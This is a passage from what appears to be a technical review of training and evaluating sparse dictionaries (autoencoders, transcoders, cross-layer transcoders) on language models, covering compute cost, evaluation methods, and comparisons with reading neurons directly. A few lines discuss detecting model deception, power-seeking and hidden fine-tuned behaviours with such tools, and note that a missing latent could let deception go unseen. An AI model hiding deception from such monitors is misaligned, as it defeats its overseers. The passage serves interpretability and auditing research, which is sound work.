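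Kernels that skip inactive latents save much more here than in an autoencoder, because an inactive latent has up to L decoder columns to skip. With m latents per layer, and only the encoder's forward pass left dense, the arithmetic falls by a factor of

$$\frac{6md\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)}{2mdL} = \frac{3(L+3)}{2}$$

If only the encoder's forward pass is dense, sparse kernels cut the arithmetic by a factor of 6 for a single layer, as before, but 43.5 for 26 layers. The CLT then needs almost no more arithmetic than the separate transcoders. If the encoder's backward pass must also be dense, the factor is only 14.5. This is close to the saving estimated by Ameisen and colleagues, who had not written such kernels, of up to L/2, or 13 for 26 layers. JumpReLU's approximate gradient complicates the sparse backward pass because it also reaches some inactive latents, though they suspected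 that this might not matter.

The kernels don't reduce the terabyte of weights, gradients and Adam state. If every accelerator holds the same number of parameters, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs the same arithmetic per accelerator as separate transcoders, but L times the network bandwidth, because it has to add up partial predictions for all L layers.

### How DeepMind trained several layers together

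McDougall and colleagues describe the same growth in Gemma Scope 2, where the input for each batch grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the parameters and the operation count of a naive implementation grow with the square of that number. A variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels reduced the growth in operations to roughly linear. To fit the parameters in memory, DeepMind split the decoder weights across many devices.

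It used as little data parallelism as possible, to avoid exchanging gradients. In the Gemma 2 2B example, every update would require exchanging 67 billion gradients, whereas the reconstructions of all 26 layers for a batch of 4,096 tokens contain only 245 million numbers.

Even with these savings, DeepMind trained full CLTs only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five models, it trained weakly causal crosscoders covering four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. A four-layer crosscoder needs 4 encoder matrices and 10 decoder matrices, less than twice the total for four separate autoencoders. A CLT for all 62 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model would need 1,953 decoder matrices. The crosscoders can show that a feature persists from one of the four layers to another, but not what happens to it in between.

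### Start from dictionaries that already work

DeepMind also saved time by building each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones. These were Matryoshka dictionaries, whose first latents already work on their own and so are a sensible selection. Simply joining the selections from each layer gave many near-duplicates, because different layers had learned the same concepts. McDougall and colleagues therefore changed the procedure:

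1. Take the first latents from the dictionary for the earliest layer.
2. For each one, find the most similar latents in the dictionaries for later layers and cross them off.
3. Move to the next layer, take the first latents that remain, and repeat.
4. Train the combined dictionary with a high target L0, and lower the target to its final value over 50,000 steps.

Similarity here is the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder column and the later latent's encoder row. It is large when the earlier latent's output would activate the later one. Suppose the decoder column is (0.6, 0.8) and two later latents have encoder rows (0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, −0.6). The dot products are 1.02 and 0, so the procedure crosses off the first latent and leaves the second available.

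The team bases the initial L0 target on the sum of the chosen latents' L0 in their original dictionaries. This target is usually higher than the team wants for the finished dictionary, but lowering it abruptly could destabilise training. At DeepMind's batch size, 50,000 steps cover about 205 million tokens.

In one crosscoder, the decoder directions moved during training but stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what the multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training settled near where it began. Comparing the crosscoder's final error with that of a randomly initialised one would give better evidence. The time saving is more plausible, because single-layer dictionaries can train independently and in parallel.

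### Anthropic's runs in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. The table gives the errors and L0 for the largest run on each model. L0 is the total number of active latents across all layers.

| Subject model | Latents in all layers | Tokens, largest run | Error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 300,000 to 10 million | about 3 billion | 11.5% | 88 |
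| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

The largest Haiku CLT had slightly fewer latents in total than Anthropic's widest Sonnet autoencoder had at one layer. For larger CLTs, the team increased training steps a little more slowly than latents and lowered the learning rate roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of compute. On Haiku, it also had to raise the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs, because L0 otherwise grew with size.

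Anthropic gave cost estimates only for the Gemma models, and Haiku's dimensions are not public, so this estimate uses the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model from the running example. A CLT with 30 million latents, trained on that model's 80 layers of 8,192 dimensions each, would have about 10 trillion parameters. Training it on 16 billion tokens without sparse kernels would take 9.8 × 10^23 operations, about 15 times as many as the running example, and cost about $1.7 million. Haiku is probably smaller than the hypothetical model, so its CLT should have cost less to train.

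### What the shared latents gained

Anthropic used its CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show how the tokens of a prompt activate latents, how those latents activate others, and how they lead to the next token. Error nodes represent what the CLT failed to reconstruct. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through latents. The completeness score is a less strict measure of how much of each important node's input comes from nodes other than error nodes.

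Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with separate transcoders for the 18-layer model, using 10 million latents for each. On one example prompt, the CLT raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, though completeness rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. On another, an analogy about capital cities, the CLT shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The separate transcoders had produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In the CLT's graph, latents at layer 1 replaced that chain.

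When the largest CLT replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. Matching on half is a strong result for such a drastic change, but it also means that the CLT alone can't replace the model.

A CLT takes more compute to train per latent, so the fairer comparison holds training compute fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on this basis, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others, even without sparse kernels. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several laboratories, reports that CLTs also generally did better than separate transcoders on GPT-2 with the number of parameters held equal, though not dramatically so. McDougall and colleagues likewise found that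 CLT graphs needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence.

The case for basic crosscoders depends more on what a team wants to measure. Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large compute budgets, a crosscoder on the 18-layer model needed about twice as much compute as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. That loss penalizes a latent for every layer it writes to. When each latent was counted only once, the crosscoder described the whole model with far fewer active latents at the same error. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers saved compute, but the loss rose steadily as the window shrank, and no window size was an especially good compromise.

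### Latents that span layers only on paper

A crosscoder's weights can also make its latents look more widely shared across layers than they are. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers of four small models. They zeroed one layer's activations at a time and measured how much each latent's value changed. A latent's score is the sum of its changes across the eight layers divided by the largest change, so it ranges from 1 to 8. For example, changes of 10, 9 and 1 at three layers and none elsewhere give a score of 2.

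The average score was about 2, although the same calculation with the lengths of the decoder columns gave more than 7. The low score isn't necessarily a failure, because if a feature persists through eight layers, reading one of them is enough to detect it, and the latent can still help to reconstruct the other seven. Standard crosscoders were also worse than single-layer autoencoders at detecting known concepts, which is more worrying.

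Demou and colleagues hid random layers from the encoder during training, which penalises latents that rely on only one layer. They also built each latent's weights from patterns shared across the dictionary instead of learning every layer's weights independently. Together, the changes reduced the reconstruction error by 25% to 50% and roughly doubled the average score. The resulting dictionary also detected known concepts better than single-layer autoencoders did. These results don't directly apply to CLTs or weakly causal crosscoders, because their latents read from only one layer by design.

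A different weakness of CLTs is that they may skip steps. Suppose layer 5 of a model computes feature B from feature A, and layer 9 computes feature C from B. A CLT could use one latent that detects A and writes both B and C. It would reconstruct both layers correctly, but the graph would omit the link from B to C.

Anthropic's sparsity penalty is small for such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder columns joined into one vector. One latent with four columns of length 1 has a joint length of 2, whereas four latents with one such column each have a combined length of 4. The same property lets a CLT replace the Copenhagen chain with a few latents, so the benefit and the risk are hard to separate. In that example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph did not show.

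Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing latents and comparing the predicted effects with the actual effects in the model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and larger dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but any step that matters needs its own experiment. Building a second graph from separate transcoders is an easy way to look for missing steps.

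### Open libraries and cheaper variants

Several groups outside the largest laboratories can now train CLTs. Draye and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s and cost about $340 at the earlier price. The CLT has about 20 billion parameters, some 20 times as many as Llama 3.2 1B. The program starts with dense decoding, because looking up individual decoder columns is slower while many latents are active, and switches to a sparse method once few enough are active.

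They call theirs the first open-source implementation for training CLTs on a model of this size, but finished CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B were already available, as Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also has a library, clt-training, which computes activations during training instead of storing them. A CLT needs the input and output of every MLP, and storing these for Llama 3.2 1B takes more than 130 TB per billion tokens.

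The drawback of EleutherAI's approach is that it can't shuffle tokens from different texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling was significantly worse. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that it made training less stable but hardly affected the final result, and they suggest that large batches reduce the need for shuffling.

Cheaper designs have had mixed results:

- **Skip transcoders** add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowered the error and improved the graph for an example prompt. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also found lower error but generally no better replacement scores, possibly because the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers.
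- **Incremental CLTs** share the decoder weights that write to each layer, so they need no more arithmetic than separate transcoders. They did about as well as separate transcoders with the same number of parameters, and matched ordinary CLTs only after the addition of a skip connection.

*Cross-Layer TopK*, from ByteDance, keeps the full set of decoders but changes how a CLT allocates its active latents. Ordinary TopK gives every layer the same number. This method pools the latents of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and keeps the 360 with the largest outputs on each token. Layer 16, one of the hardest to reconstruct, received an average of 14.4 active latents per token, while the last layer received 0.9.

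| Rule | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Pooling therefore lowers the error only slightly compared with ordinary TopK, but improves the graphs more. The large advantage over JumpReLU is less convincing, because 41% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, so that run was probably poorly tuned. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that JumpReLU worked best for CLTs, though it needed more tuning.

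Sparse decoding cuts the arithmetic about 56-fold by the paper's formulas but increases speed only 2.9-fold, so arithmetic evidently had not taken most of the time. Compute time, which includes memory access, fell from 0.80 to 0.28 seconds, and communication time fell from 0.22 to 0.07 seconds. At these speeds, the run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours on 128 GPUs instead of 111 hours.

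With 32,768 latents per layer, this CLT has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B. Doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11% each time, with no sign of levelling off, but training cost too much for the team to go further.

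## Judge whether the extra size was worth it

A wider dictionary usually has a lower reconstruction error, but a low error doesn't guarantee that its latents mean anything. In two dimensions, 360 latents pointing one degree apart could reconstruct any activation with a single active latent and an error below 0.01%, regardless of which features the activations contained. The infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 described earlier has the same flaw in any number of dimensions.

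Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no gold standard for judging a training run, because there was no list of the language model's true features to compare against. The available checks are indirect and often give conflicting results.

### What the standard checks found

The most common check is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Each of Anthropic's three Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%, but a single lower bound for all three doesn't show how much the extra width helped. The figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. Delisle and Tan compared their small autoencoders with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, allowing each method 64 active latents or components per token. The autoencoders did better, but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

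A second check is the one used for Expander autoencoders, the share of the language model's performance that remains when reconstructions replace its activations:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{rec}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

where $L_{model}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{rec}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{zero}$ its loss when the activation is set to zero. OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But Gao and colleagues also worked out how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on reconstructions. The answer was only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

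The two results are compatible because the zero baseline inflates the score. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, 9% above normal. Language-model loss falls slowly with compute, so a 9% difference can easily correspond to a tenfold difference in compute. The compute comparison is much more informative, and it suggests that the dictionary missed a lot of what makes GPT-4 better than a smaller model.

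One response is to train for predictions as well as reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. The factor α puts both terms on the same scale, and β sets their relative weight. Every step has to send gradients through the subject model, so DeepMind used this loss only for a short final phase.

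A third check is whether the dictionary contains concepts that a good one should. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks covering concepts such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the best. Wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally did better. On GPT-4, the results improved throughout training even though the autoencoder was not trained on the labels. The best latents also beat the best single dimensions of the residual stream, though those are a weak baseline.

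The fourth check is whether a short explanation can predict when a latent is active. Gao and colleagues warn that common scoring methods favour explanations that are too broad. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" scored well because it covered every case where the latent was active and was hardly penalised for also covering cases where it was inactive. This problem gets worse with size because wider dictionaries have more specific latents. Gao and colleagues also used a method that needs less compute and represents explanations as short token patterns. With it, they found that wide dictionaries with few active latents were the easiest to explain. Raising the number of active latents made these explanations worse but improved the classification results.

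Labels based on a latent's strongest activations can mislead too. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's description fitted the text that activated it. They tested latents with straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. That label fits the latent's strong activations, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the latent is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge.

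### Missing, split and absorbed concepts

Coverage most directly tests the case for width. The widest Sonnet dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even though Sonnet could list dozens of streets in many of them. A missing latent is a serious problem for anyone using a dictionary to look for dangerous behaviour, because if no deception latent is active, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the dictionary may lack a latent for that kind of deception.

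Extra latents may instead divide an existing concept, as in the San Francisco example. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be useful if the new latents distinguish real subtypes, but it makes the dictionary harder to use if a researcher has to find all eleven San Francisco latents to follow one concept.

Absorption is a worse form of the problem, because it leaves a general latent with exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). On most words starting with S, the activation is (1, 0), and on "short" it is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations perfectly:

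| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Encoder rows | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Values on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| L1 penalty on "short", before λ | 2 | 1.41 |

Training favors the absorbed version because it uses one latent on "short" instead of two. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", and someone who looked only at its activating examples would have no reason to suspect this. The training objective causes the problem, so a lower loss won't fix it. A wider dictionary also has more latents available for individual words, which creates more opportunities for absorption.

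The Matryoshka design mentioned earlier tries to prevent this. It chooses several increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < n$ and adds up the errors of the reconstructions that use only the first $m_j$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j}\|_2^2$$

Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for "short". With separate latents, the first group reconstructs "short" as (1, 0), with an error of 1, but with absorbed latents it returns (0, 0), with an error of 2. Absorption now increases the first group's error, which can outweigh the benefit of having fewer active latents. General concepts tend to end up in the first group and specific ones in later groups, although latents within a group can still absorb one another.

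Matryoshka training with five sizes instead of one could more than double a sparse training step of 270 milliseconds at the width of the running example. Each extra reconstruction would need its own sum across accelerators, which takes about 86 milliseconds by the earlier estimate.

### Train the dictionary twice

If latents reflect something in the language model, a second training run with a new random seed should find many of them again, but in the earlier experiments it often didn't. In work that Delisle and Tan cite, two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents.

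The sparsity rule affects how reliably latents reappear across training runs more than the usual comparisons suggest. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to a TopK autoencoder. The share of its 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty reached at least 95% on all eight models compared. Newer designs dropped this penalty, but reconstruction scores couldn't reveal its benefit. However, most of the important latents in the modified TopK autoencoder still pointed partly along the dominant direction, so a latent can reappear reliably without representing a useful concept.

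*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests whether extra width produces more latents that reappear in a second run. It reports results for pairs of TopK transcoders of increasing width for one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents per token. A latent counts as reproduced if its encoder row and decoder column each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of one latent in the second run.

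| Width | Reproduced latents | Share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

Making the dictionary about 32 times wider therefore produced only 2.2 times as many reproducible latents. This is some of the strongest evidence against using wider dictionaries, but short training could explain part of it. In a related run of 15,000 steps, many of the latents that weren't reproducible stayed close to their random starting directions, and Ghosh and Mathai found that latents keep settling long after the error has levelled off. Two wide dictionaries could also divide the same concept in different ways, so that neither contains a close match for the other's latents. Comparing the concepts each run covers would separate these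 explanations better than matching latents by direction.

### Compare the dictionary with simpler tools

A dictionary can also be worth training if it does a job better than a method that needs less compute. SAEBench, a set of tests from 2025, scores dictionaries on tasks such as detecting concepts and separating related ones. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve these scores, which undermines much of the case for choosing designs by their reconstruction error.

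*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which means changing the models' behaviour in a chosen direction. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal, reports that autoencoders perform comparably to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, if researchers select and label the latents properly. So some of the original gap probably came from using the wrong latents, and finding the right ones is still a practical problem when there are millions to choose from.

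Dictionaries have had more trouble detecting known concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* cites a 2025 comparison in which autoencoders did not beat logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 for detecting harmful intent in user requests. Ordinary linear probes, which learn one direction from labelled examples, were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while probes that used a few dictionary latents generalised less well. The team then deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, although it released Gemma Scope 2 that December. In that release, McDougall and colleagues say that training a full set of good dictionaries is still expensive compared with probes and steering vectors.

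This outcome isn't very surprising, because a linear probe learns from labels for the exact concept and can use any direction in the activation. A dictionary learns without labels, and its latents lose whatever the reconstruction leaves out. If someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe is the obvious choice. A dictionary is better tested on tasks where nobody has specified in advance what to look for.

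### Jobs that start without labels

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes several attempts to use dictionaries in model development. The team trained the dictionaries on every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

Debugging is the simplest use. One Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they activated, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese. The team then used latents like this one in an extra fine-tuning loss that discourages language switching. For reinforcement learning, it amplified latents linked to repetition to generate examples of endless repetition, which are otherwise rare, so that the model could learn to avoid them.

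The most original application estimates whether a benchmark contains redundant questions without running a large set of models on it. Let F be the set of latents active on at least one of its N questions, and let $c_n$ be the average share of F that a random sample of n questions activates. The redundancy score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

If four questions all activate the same 50 latents, the score is 4/50 = 0.08. If each activates 50 latents that none of the others do, then |F| is 200, the values of $c_n$ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is 0.0125.

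The Qwen team compared this score with a direct measure of how well small samples of questions preserve the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions, which probably explains part of the agreement. But benchmark size can't explain all of it, because GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, came out as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000 questions.

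Latents can also show which benchmarks overlap. Of the latents active on GSM8K, 63% were also active on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 10% of MATH's latents were active on GSM8K. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap in latents correlated with similarity in model scores at 0.68, and at 0.76 after the team controlled for general ability. A linear probe can't easily do this, because nobody has a list of the skills to probe for.

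The toxicity detector is weaker evidence for dictionaries. For each language, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and selected the latents whose activity differed most between them. It then classified a new text as toxic if any selected latent was active anywhere in the text. In English, this rule scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Latents selected in English also worked in many other languages. The rule is easy to inspect, but it needs labels, so the natural comparison is a linear probe trained on the same 4,000 texts.

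None of these results depended on very large dictionaries. The widest in *Qwen-Scope* had about 128,000 latents, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI's largest. These results show that dictionaries can be useful, but not that millions of latents make them more useful. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code with their much wider dictionaries, but cautioned against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lying without itself lying.

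### The case for reading the neurons directly

A growing number of researchers argue that much of this work doesn't need a dictionary. Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because neurons looked uninterpretable. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job expands to include related things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

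Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job, which is a weakness. Someone who has watched the neuron develop can see how "do it yourself" connects to "iy", but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call the two unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more measurements from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

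*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, approaches the question by looking at neurons' outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so its effect may be simpler than the list of texts that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

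Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron could still serve different purposes in different texts, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also read the outputs with the J-lens, which averages a direction's effects over many tokens to estimate which concepts it represents. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that noisy positions corrupt this average, and that an improved version of the lens recovers the model's intermediate reasoning steps more reliably.

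*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Finding such behaviours is one of the best reasons to have an unsupervised dictionary, and neurons are already in the model and need no extra training.

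### Neurons and dictionaries on the same tests

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran SAEBench on the neurons of five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They treat an MLP layer as a memory, where each neuron's input weights are a key and its output weights are the value that the key retrieves. These keys and values have the same form as an autoencoder's encoder rows and decoder columns, so the same tests apply. The table shows results for the middle layers of two models. Lower scores are better for absorption, and higher scores are better for detecting concepts.

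| Units tested | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Detection, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3.1 8B | Detection, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.097 | 0.879 |
| All neurons | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.876 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.832 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.007 | 0.798 | 0.002 | 0.837 |

Neurons nearly match the latents at detecting concepts and have almost no absorption. But a model with random weights does nearly as well, and on Gemma it beats the ten strongest neurons. Because the test barely distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, it is weak evidence for either neurons or latents. The autoencoders were also narrow, with about 16,000 and 32,000 latents, so the comparison doesn't show what a very wide one could add.

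*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* challenges the value of the extra size more directly. It searches 13 public transcoders, for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, for latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-matching latents produced 58% of activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They also made up more than half of the reproducible latents at most widths in the earlier experiment. The million-latent transcoder had 22,000 reproducible latents, close to the 20,480 neuron poles in the layer it imitates.

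In a comparison on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons and adding one trained linear map disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did. The transcoders had a lower reconstruction error, so some of what they reconstructed evidently had little effect on the model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

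These findings apply most clearly to transcoders, which imitate MLP layers and so have neurons to copy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries describe the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of attention layers and has no neurons of its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does not test dictionaries for the residual stream. It also focuses on strong activations. When the test included weaker ones, neurons became noticeably harder to interpret than transcoder latents.

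### Where a dictionary still has an advantage

Even if each neuron is readable on its own, there may be too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong reply to Goodfire, reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models have between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

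Spread over the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only 235 active latents across all layers. This comparison favors the transcoder, which left 21.7% of the variance unexplained. A trained linear map like the one used on Gemma 3 4B might also greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Still, a person tracing a computation needs a short list, and it is unclear whether neurons alone can provide one for a large model without losing much of the model's performance.

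In the same reply, inneratom-ai questions whether Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model made neurons look cleaner, since such a model sorts tokens before they reach an expert's neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself. In another LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results hold for closed models, though some of the results probably do.

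A dictionary's clearest advantage over neurons is on rare, specific concepts, which are also the main reason to make a dictionary wider. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes a search for units that each detect one of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder latent's strongest activation fell on the phrase itself. For neurons in dense models, the figure was close to zero, even though classifiers built on those neurons looked nearly perfect. The figure was 20.1% for neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. It is unclear whether the language model uses a separate feature for each phrase or the dictionary has only learned that the phrases are common in text. Nobody has published this comparison for a dictionary with tens of millions of latents, where the advantage on rare concepts should be largest.

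## Find the people, compute and model access

In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained much wider dictionaries than anyone else, or many more of them. All three build frontier language models, so their interpretability researchers had clusters for their own jobs, the weights of models that outsiders can't download, and colleagues who run very large training jobs. Any of these advantages could explain their lead.

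Smaller teams now train dictionaries too. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a set of dictionaries that a team from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology trained on 14 GPUs. The table lists the main runs since 2023.

| Year | Group | Subject model | Widest dictionary | Reported scale | Model weights |
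|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | One-layer research model | 131,072 | 8 billion activations | Closed |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | Three dictionaries at one layer | Closed |
| 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion tokens, sharded 512 ways | Closed |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2, up to 27B | 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary, on TPUv3 and TPUv5p chips | Open |
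| 2024 | Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes (Llama Scope) | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 256 dictionaries | Open |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million over all layers | About 16 billion tokens | Closed |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3, up to 27B | 1 million | 110 petabytes of activations | Open |
| 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen-Scope) | Seven Qwen models, up to 35B | About 128,000 | Every layer of each model | Open |
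| 2026 | Alibaba and Beijing Institute of Technology (Qwen3-Instruct SAE) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | About 65,000 on the 1.7B model | 9 billion tokens of text, 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs | Open |

Llama Scope's dictionaries have 8 or 32 latents per residual stream dimension, far fewer than Anthropic's widest dictionary for Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's dimensions, but even if there were 16,384, that dictionary would have 2,048 latents per dimension.

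Every dictionary in the table with far more than a million latents was trained on a closed model. DeepMind also had skilled engineers, plenty of compute and its own frontier models, but it stopped at about a million latents. Part of the gap in width is due to DeepMind's different goal, which was to give other researchers a broad set of dictionaries.

### Which pretraining skills carry over

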